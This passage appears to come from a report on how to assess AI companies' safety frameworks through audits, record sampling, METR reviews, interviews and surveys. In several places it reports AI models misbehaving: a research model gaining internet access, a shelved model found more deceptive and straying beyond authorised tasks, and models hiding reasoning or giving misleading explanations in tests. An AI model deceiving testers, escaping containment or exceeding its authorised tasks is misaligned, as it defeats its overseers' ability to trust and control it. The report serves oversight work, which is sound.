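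Gallagher accepts that the pressure was real but argues for imposing rules on every company, because others will follow if even the one with the strongest safety reputation abandons its central promise. In 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate limits on returns.

Both sides therefore agree that a promise to pause unilaterally was hard to sustain. They disagree about what was lost by removing it. If Anthropic would never have paused, the new text is more honest and little has changed in practice, but if the old promise made Anthropic more careful as it approached a threshold, the company has lost a useful constraint. Internal records of decisions made under the earlier versions might settle this, but the text of version 3 can't.

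At the Seoul summit in 2024, Anthropic and other companies promised, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Assessors can still judge Anthropic against that promise, even if the company has withdrawn it in another document.

The assessor first has to establish whether the promise came due before the company withdrew it. If a model had already crossed the threshold and the company neither applied the safeguards nor paused, the verdict is "not met", even if the new version of the framework allows this. If no model had crossed it, the verdict is "not applicable", with a note of when and why the company withdrew the promise. A company that rewrites a rule just as a model approaches the threshold deserves more suspicion than one that does so a year earlier.

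Withdrawals can also distort a percentage score. If a company makes 20 promises in its framework, keeps 12, breaks three and withdraws five before they fall due, it scores 80 per cent (12 out of 15) when the withdrawn promises are left out and 60 per cent (12 out of 20) when they are counted. The first score measures how well the company kept the promises that came due, and the second measures how much of the original framework it carried out. Publishing only the first would let a company raise its score by withdrawing its hardest promises.

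A company's rules for revising its framework are also commitments, and they are often easier to test. OpenAI promises to publish material changes to its Frontier Governance Framework, with reasons, within 30 days. An assessor can test this promise by comparing saved copies of the framework and checking the dates.

### Did a framework stop anything?

Several events in 2026 suggest that safety rules constrain companies. To credit a framework for a company's decision to stop, an assessor has to find the clause that required it, because the company might have stopped for legal, commercial or technical reasons.

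In August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical cyber rating for Astra, which was still in development. It paused activities involving the model if they did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires extra safeguards during development for models that have reached Critical or that the company forecasts will reach it. OpenAI had not finalized the rating, but the pause is close to what the framework requires, so the framework probably had some influence on the decision to pause.

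The framework has a stronger rule for models that reach Critical, under which OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The company rated Astra Critical on 1 September and published the model's system card two days later. *Path to Astra* includes a section on the safeguards required at that level, so OpenAI had specified some safeguards by then. Outsiders can't tell whether it kept developing the model before it had a standard to apply.

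Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework that August. An assessor would therefore need to establish which rules applied on each date before deciding whether the company had complied. The rule is also less restrictive than it sounds, because OpenAI can end the halt by writing the standard it is waiting for. Still, the measures OpenAI adopted included new monitoring, whose overhead Constantin puts at about 20 per cent of computing power.

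OpenAI announced two broader pauses. Axios reported that on 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

Version 2 of the framework did not clearly require the second pause. It required OpenAI to review its safeguards if it found evidence that they were not working, but OpenAI could do that without stopping training. If the research model had reached Critical, OpenAI also needed adequate safeguards during development, and an escape onto the internet would be good evidence that it lacked them. An assessor would therefore have to get the model's rating from OpenAI to determine whether the framework required the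 pause.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that safety tests can stop a release. The company had planned to launch the model in October. Safety chief Saachi Jain said it had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

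The clause disputed in February would not have required OpenAI to cancel this launch, because it concerns internal use. The framework's general rule might have, since it bars the company from deploying a High model until it has sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. But OpenAI attributes the decision to its "safety standards", a broader term that may cover more than the framework. The tests evidently influenced the decision, but the public evidence doesn't show that a written commitment required it.

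In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based this on the progress it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy counts expected acceleration as well as observed acceleration, so the declaration followed from the policy's wording, provided that the company's forecast was sincere.

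Karnofsky had warned that severe consequences discourage a company from admitting that a model is dangerous. Nine months after removing the pause, Anthropic declared a threshold met without waiting for proof, which is some evidence for his argument. But there are other explanations. METR had published its own estimate of Anthropic's acceleration five days earlier, and a company preparing to sell shares has legal reasons to tell investors about its risks. The declaration also had less serious consequences for Anthropic because it could not trigger a mandatory pause. To find out whether the policy constrained Anthropic, an assessor would have to list what the policy requires once the threshold is met and check whether the company does each of those things.

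## Audits and reviews with access to internal records

Outsiders could not tell from the GPT-5.3-Codex system card whether OpenAI's security controls met its own High standard. Someone who could read the company's permission settings and access logs might well find out, but few people can. State auditors have legal powers, but reviewers usually need an AI company's invitation, so the company has a say in what they see and what they may publish.

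### Existence, design and operation

A control is a measure meant to prevent a problem, such as a limit on who can copy a model's weights. An auditor can ask whether the control exists, whether it is designed well enough to work, and whether it operated throughout the period under review. Commercial security audits already separate these questions. A SOC 2 Type 1 report, a common kind of audit report on technology companies, covers the design of a company's controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period, usually several months.

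Suppose a company promises that only named employees can copy its model weights, and only after a colleague approves the request. The table lists the evidence an auditor would need to check that promise.

| Question | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Does the control exist? | The written rule, the current list of people with access, and a demonstration in which someone not on the list tries to copy the weights and fails | The company may have switched the control on last week |
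| Is it well designed? | A map of every place that holds a copy of the weights, including backups; a list of administrators who can change permissions; results from testers who tried to get round the control | Staff may bypass it in practice |
| Did it operate throughout the period? | Complete logs of copying and permission changes, matched with the approvals and with the dates on which people left or changed jobs | Someone may have used a route that leaves no entry in the log |

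A company can probably satisfy an auditor about existence in an afternoon. Demonstrating operation takes much more work, because the auditor needs records from the whole period, including weeks when nobody expected an audit. Wang and colleagues scored companies on their published documents, so they could learn something about existence and design but hardly anything about operation.

Anthropic's classifiers, automated filters that check a model's conversations, are meant to stop anyone from getting help with a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company first deployed models with these filters in May 2025 but did not run them on contractors' chats until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 risk report and had not noticed it earlier, as rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*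 (2026) points out. An auditor who visited in December 2025, read the policy and watched the filters block a dangerous request would probably have found nothing wrong.

### What sixty clean records prove

Auditors rarely have time to read every record, so they usually draw a sample. Suppose an auditor picks *n* records at random from a large set and finds no failures. If a fraction *p* of all the records are failures, each pick is clean with probability 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

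To set an upper limit on *p*, the auditor looks for the failure rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

With 60 clean records, the limit is 3/60, or 5 per cent (4.9 per cent if the equation is solved exactly). If the true failure rate were any higher, a sample of 60 would contain one or more failures at least 95 times in 100. One failure among the 60 would raise the limit to about 7.7 per cent.

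For many purposes a limit of 5 per cent is good enough. If a company promises to review incident reports within a week, an auditor might accept one in twenty being late. The same limit is nearly useless for model weights. In a log of 10,000 copying events, 60 clean records are compatible with almost 500 unapproved copies, and a single unapproved copy would be enough to lose the model. If the log contained one theft, the sample would have a 0.6 per cent chance of including it. Lowering the limit to one failure in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean records, three times as many as the log contains. The auditor would do better to have a computer match every entry with an approval.

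The formula also assumes that the auditor chose the records at random. If the company chose them, a sample with no failures shows only that the company had at least that many clean records. A company with failures in 940 of its 1,000 records could still hand over the 60 that had none.

A random sample cannot reveal problems in records missing from the list it is drawn from. An auditor who sampled only customers' conversations with Anthropic's models would have missed the gap in the filters, however large the sample, because the gap was in contractors' conversations. So before sampling, the auditor has to check the list against an independent source, such as billing or computing records for a list of conversations.

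Auditors can also miss failures in the records they check. If they detect only half the failures, finding none in 60 records puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 10 per cent, rather than 5.

### When the records contradict the document

In July 2026 Anthropic searched more than 140,000 past test runs and found that test environments described as offline had internet access. Anyone who had checked only the description would have concluded that the environments were isolated. The claim that an environment is offline is unusually well suited to testing, because a single successful connection to an outside address disproves it.

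Searching every run can also find rare cases that a small sample would probably miss. If 14 of 140,000 runs had contained such a connection (the 14 is invented), a random sample of 60 would have missed all of them more than 99% of the time.

However, a search finds only the traces it is designed to find. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of AI agents hacking third parties. This is reassuring about the agents' behavior, but it does not show that the environments were sealed, because an agent could have internet access without attacking anyone.

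Anthropic searched its own records, so its finding is a self-report. It is easier to believe than most self-reports because it was embarrassing for the company. If the search had found nothing, outsiders would have had much better reason to ask who designed it and whether someone else could repeat it.

### A proposal for auditing AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes making outside checks of this kind routine. It defines frontier AI auditing as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims", plus an evaluation of the developers' systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would need deep, secure access to non-public information for both tasks.

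Miles Brundage led policy research at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, an auditing institute launched in the same month as the proposal, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The 48 authors include three people from METR and a few from companies that could sell tests or insurance, so some of them stand to benefit from more auditing. Not all of them endorse every claim.

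Auditors would look at the whole company, not just its released models, because a model can do harm even when only employees use it. They would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Access and what auditors take on trust | Status |
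|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about a particular system | The best of current practice, recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of risks across the company | Recommended as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Auditors take fewer assumptions for granted and examine more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
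| AAL-4 | Enough access to rule out deception by the company on anything that matters | Not yet feasible |

Depending on the audit's level and scope, auditors could examine a model's internal workings, its training, the company's allocation of computing power, and records of safety decisions, and could interview staff. Part of the audit team might read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system might also summarise information that the company will not show to any outsider, though the auditors would then have to trust the summary.

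Secrecy can also protect the auditor's tests. MINT Research quotes Google DeepMind staff describing an arrangement in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", so the company cannot prepare its model for them. It also reports that the law is beginning to require access for auditors, and that AVERI endorsed the Illinois bill that became SB 315.

The two levels that are not yet feasible require verification that auditors cannot do today. An auditor can examine the logs a company provides but cannot rule out that the company has altered or omitted some. Current audits therefore work best on careless or overconfident companies, and much less well on those determined to deceive. Brundage and colleagues want philanthropists, governments and AI companies to pay for research that would make this verification possible.

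Brundage and colleagues are less definite about who should pay for the audits. In other industries the audited company usually pays, which gives the auditor a reason to keep the client happy. They call for urgent work on alternatives. In the meantime they would standardise contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, make people wait before moving between auditors and AI companies, and require auditors to disclose financial ties. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the PCAOB, the American body that oversees the auditors of listed companies.

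A new model or a change of settings can make a correct audit conclusion about an AI company misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each conclusion to state its assumptions and to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. For example, an auditor might write that the finding on access to model weights is valid only until the company moves its models to a new data centre.

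Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to talk about verifying and auditing, because AI companies do not make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. There is also no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Her objection is strongest for the design of controls. An auditor can establish that a company monitored its AI agents all year, but can't say much about whether the monitor is good enough if nobody knows what a good one would catch. The objection is weaker for access to model weights, where the computer security industry has decades of experience.

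### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR published two reviews of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) investigated whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of the speed-up came from AI, and what might slow it down. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) checked what Anthropic had written on the subject in August.

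The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked for eleven weeks on METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic is improving its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a newsletter post by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes the assessment at length, including a list of what METR saw. Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, measures of computing power, staff numbers, internal surveys, counts of code changes, and about 15 interviews. It refused a small number of requests and kept the most sensitive topics out of the interviews. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

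Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which METR estimates has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up, but called that judgement substantially uncertain.

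The comparison with the August risk report is more useful to an assessor because it checks something Anthropic had told the public. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had considerably sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

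The public sentence may well have been literally true, since 1.97 is less than two, but few readers would have guessed from it that the company thought it might already have passed two. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This finding is about the period the August report covered, so it does not depend on METR's later estimate for October.

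Even if Anthropic understated the speed-up, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It published this view five days before Anthropic declared that its AI research threshold had been met.

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

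Readers can still check some of the findings. The quotations from the two versions of the risk report are public, so anyone can judge whether one understates the other, and statisticians can dispute the benchmark analysis. METR also saw no evidence of significant limits on computing power, data or new methods that would stop progress within 12 months, but this finding is much harder to assess because Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis. METR's own view of these limits changed several times as it received more detailed information, so a shorter investigation might have reached a different answer.

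Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. The safety argument is serious, because faster progress at several companies would leave everyone less time to make AI safe. But both reasons could justify hiding the same pages, and outsiders can't tell which one led to a particular redaction.

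### Who sets the terms

Because of their scope, none of METR's three reviews established whether Anthropic's limits on access to its model weights had operated throughout the year. In October METR had published a lighter review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). That section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes passages on the security of model weights and on sandboxing, which means running models in sealed environments. An auditor could test such controls against logs, but Jurkovic and colleagues worked solely from the company's internal version of the report. The November team had extensive internal records but was studying the speed of research.

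The terms of publication differed too. The table also includes the arrangement announced in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), under which a METR team works inside the company. McCandlish says the November assessment began well before that arrangement and is separate from it.

| Arrangement | What METR can see | Anthropic's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| October review of misalignment risks | The internal risk report | It could veto the review or redact any part, but redacted nothing |
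| November reviews of research speed | The private risk report, extensive internal data and interviews | It could redact any non-public information, and removed most of the most informative evidence |
| Team inside the company, announced in October | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see | It has no veto, and can redact only narrow categories such as customer data and details of model architecture |

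The amount of redaction is a poor measure of how freely a reviewer could write. Anthropic had the most power over the October review but removed nothing, probably because a short review of a single document contained few secrets. It made extensive redactions in November because METR had seen a lot of internal material.

In November, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. This right is modest but important, because readers who know that evidence is missing can discount the conclusion accordingly. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR similarly stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, no other redacted information was important to its conclusions.

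Payment was a smaller problem. KSL reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no fee from the companies it assesses, although they give it free tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for use of their models. Bot Mutiny adds that METR used the tokens for this assessment mostly to analyse data. A reviewer that takes no fee can still lose its access, and may hesitate to offend AI companies if its reputation rests on seeing inside them.

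METR's published verdicts suggest that it has not hesitated much to criticise Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's previous report on the same risks did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the size and framing of a staff survey behind it. Six months later, it said publicly that the next report understated the speed-up. But an independent reviewer can still accept limits the company sets. In the earlier case, METR did not examine whether Anthropic had been right to leave the internal evidence out of its public report, as its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* makes clear.

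Anthropic's standard for independence is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. The new METR team's arrangement is in slight tension with the last condition, because its six members use Anthropic's hardware, office space and internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Close access requires some dependence of this kind, and bank examiners who work inside large banks accept something similar. METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes a lower tier in which organisations such as SecureBio, a biosafety non-profit, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

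Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of documents, and points out that banks have whole teams of resident examiners. As a rough guide, the November assessment took about 28 person-weeks to study one subject, so six people could finish about ten such studies a year. That might be enough to test the most important promises in one company's safety framework, if the team, not the company, chooses what to test.

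People outside the company can still see evidence that is redacted from a public report. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary or redacted version while giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic for what it knows. McCandlish's worry about a road map is a good reason to withhold the missing pages from other developers, but a much weaker reason to withhold them from an official bound to secrecy.

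## Interviews, surveys and whistleblowers

Interviews can reveal failures that logs and approval forms don't show, such as a safety review that never took place because nobody knew to ask for one. Employees can tell an assessor whether they have heard of a rule, who can overrule it, and what happened the last time it could have delayed a product. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed people at technology companies about such things. They also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company.

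One in six is a very rough estimate. Even if the six had been a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from below 1 to about 64 per cent. Some of their companies may also not have had such a team. But product managers often decide whether there is time for an ethics review. If a team exists but they have never heard of it, its rules can't have much effect on their work.

### Asking about the last real case

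If a company promises that a safety team will review every model before launch and can delay the launch, an assessor would want to interview the executive who approved the rule, the managers who run launches, the engineers who would have to stop work, and the reviewers themselves. People outside the safety team matter most because they have to obey its decisions. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) draws on interviews with 26 AI ethics professionals at eight companies. The researchers looked for some of them by searching LinkedIn for terms such as "responsible AI". This is a sensible way to find people who know the work, but they can't speak for the colleagues they are trying to influence.

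An interview about a company's safety policy should start with its most recent model launch. The interviewer should ask when the safety team first saw the model, whether it asked for changes, and what happened to the launch date. Questions about what the policy requires should come afterwards, because people who have just recited a policy tend to fit their story to it. Asking about the most recent launch also stops them from choosing the one that makes the company look best or worst.

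The interview guide in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (2024) includes a very useful question about whether an individual engineer can put a safeguard in place or whether that takes someone higher up. But the main part of the interview opens with a question about what causes responsible AI "to be a priority", which assumes that it is one. It would be safer to ask what the team did the last time responsible AI work clashed with a deadline.

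Removing interviewees' names is often not enough to protect them, since a company may have only one person in a given job. Ali and colleagues changed the names of both interviewees and companies, and took notes instead of recording the four people who thought a recording too risky. Because the company names were changed, readers can't connect the findings to a particular company's promises. An assessor who needs a verdict on one company can name it and describe the sources' jobs only vaguely.

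Two people should then code the answers separately, using categories they set in advance. For the launch review, they might record whether each person knew the rule without prompting, who that person said could overrule it, and whether the last case ended in a change, a delay, an override or nothing. If executives say the safety team has the final word and engineers say the head of product does, the disagreement is also a finding.

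The last step is to check the answers against launch calendars, approvals and messages. The French auditors, who interviewed about fifty people, could do this because they also had access to the files. Without such access, an assessor can at least separate what people saw themselves from what they heard from others, and look for a second witness who didn't get the story from the first.

Interviews, like samples of records, are much better at finding common problems than rare ones. If one employee in ten has seen a manager override a review, there is about a 7 per cent chance that nobody in a random sample of 25 interviewees will have seen it. If only one in fifty has seen it, the chance is 60 per cent.

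### What the interview studies found

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, for 30 to 70 minutes each. Most worked or had worked on ethics or responsible AI, and four worked in machine learning without that focus. Many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from their company's lawyers.

The interviewees found most product teams friendly but had little authority over them, so they relied on persuasion. Their concerns were most likely to have no effect when a launch was close. Companies judged teams on measures such as revenue and monthly users, and few interviewees could prove that an ethics change was worthwhile by those measures. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships their work depended on. One intern had three bosses in three months. A minority described a firmer process, in which a mandatory assessment could send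 a sensitive product to a committee for approval.

One interview shows why testimony needs checking. A director at a large company said he had never needed to consult its fairness team, and that ethical problems "rarely surface" because the company was well managed. But academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms. The director may have been loyal to the company or unaware of the problem.

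The refusals limit what the interviews can show about how common these problems were. If, hypothetically, 20 of the 25 interviewees had described a launch that went ahead despite an ethics concern, the share of all 150 people contacted who had such a story could be anywhere from 13 per cent, if nobody else had one, to 97 per cent, if everyone else did.

The study also predates most safety frameworks. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025, 106 of which used interviews. It found that the work had become more formal since 2023, with more specialist jobs, routine fairness tests and internal audits. For one of the studies, Vaast returned in 2023 to 26 people interviewed in 2020, who thought their field was taking AI ethics more seriously. Returning to the same people is a good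 way to detect change, because differences in their answers can't come from a change of sample.

However, more than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies give this work lower priority than other AI development. Studies from 2025 still report this complaint, including one in which practitioners said tight deadlines had reduced their bias tests to surface-level checks. So the decoupling that Ali and colleagues described has probably narrowed more in companies' written policies than in their budgets and schedules.

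The figure of 120 refers to papers, not companies. People who work on responsible AI also have an obvious reason to want more resources for it. Only three of the studies observed people at work, and only nine included participants from Asia. Deng and colleagues take their main examples from fairness, explanations of models' decisions and documentation. These are very different from a rule about when to stop training a dangerous model, so there is still little interview evidence on safety frameworks.

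### A survey that companies answer about themselves

The Future of Life Institute sent nine companies a 34-question survey for its July 2026 index. Sixteen questions were about whistleblowing, six about outside testing, three about the use of models inside the company and nine about other safety practices. Companies mostly chose from set answers, could skip questions and knew that the institute would publish their replies. The replies are official self-reports, so they can't replace interviews with staff.

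One question was how far each company had implemented its own safety framework. The table shows the answers and the institute's score for each company's whistleblowing policy.

| Company | Framework implemented? | Whistleblowing questions | Policy score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Fully | Skipped, reporting no changes since last year | 5.6 |
| Anthropic | Substantially | Answered | 5.7 |
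| Meta | Substantially | Answered | 4.7 |
| OpenAI | In progress | Answered | 5.4 |
| Z.ai | No framework published | Skipped, reporting no changes since last year | 0.0 |
| xAI | No reply | No reply | 1.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No reply | No reply | 0.5 |
| Mistral | No reply | No reply | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | No reply | No reply | 0.0 |

OpenAI's answer is the most informative, because the company had little to gain by admitting that it had not finished. Anthropic and Meta did not list the parts they had yet to implement, although the question asked them to. Google DeepMind's answer of "fully" may be true, or it may reflect a more generous view of what counts as implemented.

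OpenAI also admitted that outside testers had finished their work only after the model was in broad use inside the company. A reader who knew only that outsiders had tested the model before its public release might have assumed that they had also tested it before most employees used it.

Other answers don't quite match their own explanations. OpenAI chose "full" protection when asked whether its policy protects employees who go to outsiders, such as regulators, journalists or civil-society groups, when internal channels fail. But its note mentions only government agencies that enforce laws, and the institute gave it 5 out of 10 for protecting disclosures to the media. Google said it had documented every change to its latest model after the final safety tests, then explained that the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro left out some very minor ones. That explanation also appears in OpenAI's column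 of the index, so a careless reader could attribute the omissions to OpenAI.

The institute gave a whistleblowing policy no points wherever it had no information. This is reasonable if the score measures what a company has shown to outsiders, but a zero doesn't show that employees lack protection. For xAI, the institute reused answers from the previous survey. Google scored almost as high as Anthropic, although Anthropic's policy is public and Google's score is based on the company's own description of a policy that outsiders can't read.

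Answering the survey may also improve a company's overall rank. In the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition, xAI had answered and Meta had not. In the July 2026 edition, Meta had answered and xAI had not, and Meta rose from sixth to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Meta had also published a more detailed framework between the two editions, so answering the survey can't fully explain its rise.

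### One-fifth of the computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this effort over four years. OpenAI did not publish how it divided its computing power, so nobody outside the company could check whether it kept this promise without information from insiders.

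In May 2024 Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned and wrote on X that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI dissolved the team that month. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to 20 per cent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more compute. Leike soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, which is a reason to treat his complaint with some caution. But he made it under his own name, and it matched the other accounts.

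The team apparently never learned how OpenAI would calculate the 20 per cent. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the company had secured 100 units of computing a year by July 2023 and the team received four in its first year.

| Reading of the promise | Units due in the first year | Team with four units |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent in each of the four years | 20 | Far behind |
| 20 units in total, spread evenly | 5 | Slightly behind |
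| 20 units in total, mostly in the last year | 1, for example | Ahead |
| 20 per cent of current computing, for all safety work | 20, or more if computing has grown | Unclear, because other teams' work counts |

OpenAI adopted a reading close to the last one. After five senators asked whether the company would honour the promise, Sam Altman wrote in August 2024 that OpenAI was committed to allocating at least 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". OpenAI also told the senators that it had never meant the promise for a single team.

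That defence is partly right, because the 2023 announcement said that many teams would contribute. But it described the superintelligence work as additional to OpenAI's existing work on the safety of current models, so counting all safety work makes the promise easier to keep. Measuring the promise against current computing resources instead of those "secured to date" could make it harder to keep, since OpenAI's computing power was growing fast.

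If the sources were right and the promise required 20 per cent each year, OpenAI broke it in the first year. If the promise was only for a four-year total, the deadline is July 2027 and the verdict until then is "not applicable". The verdict on Altman's version is "not shown" because he gave no figures. The testimony can't establish which reading OpenAI intended, but it shows that an assessor should ask for the computing time each project used and any document that defined the 20 per cent.

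### Employees' doubts about release

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, Axios cited more than two dozen sources. Some of them thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* adds that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security. Both articles retell the Axios story, so neither independently confirms it.

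Axios spoke to two dozen sources, which is a lot for a news story and enough to establish a serious internal dispute. But the companies employ thousands of people, and readers don't know whom Axios approached or who declined, so they can't infer from that number what share of employees has these doubts.

Readers should also separate what the sources observed from what they fear. According to an IBTimes UK article about the Axios story, the sources said that some models hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations in tests, which someone with the test logs could check. Some employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety. That is a prediction about other people's decisions, and the article notes that the Axios story includes no executive's response to it.

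In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described an Anthropic report on a stronger model that the company used heavily but did not plan to release. Anthropic called such exploratory models a standard part of its research and said the improvement was smaller than an earlier jump between its models. Anthropic's report confirms that the company was keeping a stronger model internal, but does not show that it did so because employees thought the model unsafe.

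Axios' *AI+* (2026) reported in February that some insiders were quitting in protest. In August, a source in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described "a lot of real concern" among researchers. In September, Marks, a researcher who was leaving Anthropic, said publicly that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Fortune (2026). A named witness is easier to question than an anonymous one, but this is one person's impression of his colleagues. An anonymous staff survey with results by seniority could test it.

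None of this shows that either company broke a commitment. Their frameworks are supposed to make people hesitate before releasing a dangerous model, so an argument about release may mean the rules are working. The testimony would be evidence of a breach if a company released a model even though its own tests did not meet a condition in its framework. An interviewer would therefore ask these employees which test worried them, which rule applied and who made the decision.

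### Loyalty, grievance and the law

People who agree to talk differ from those who don't. Employees who own shares in their company could lose money if they alarm investors, and many like their colleagues and believe in the work. Former employees may be freer to speak, but they may also have a grievance or a new employer that benefits from their criticism. A motive doesn't make a claim false, but it is a reason to look for corroboration, including when someone hoping for promotion praises the company.

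Secrecy agreements can silence people regardless of their views. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements barred many former employees from criticising the company and allowed it to cancel shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped these terms after they became public, and said it had never used the power to cancel shares. In 2026, it told the Future of Life Institute that it now used non-disparagement clauses only in specific mutual agreements, and that its confidentiality clauses did not restrict internal reports or reports to regulators.

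At Meta, an emergency arbitration ruling prohibits Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director, from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, and sets a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. The institute gave Meta no points on whether it exempts safety concerns from non-disparagement agreements. Claims of retaliation can also fail, as when a British tribunal dismissed all three claims of a Google sales employee who said the company had made her redundant for reporting a manager.

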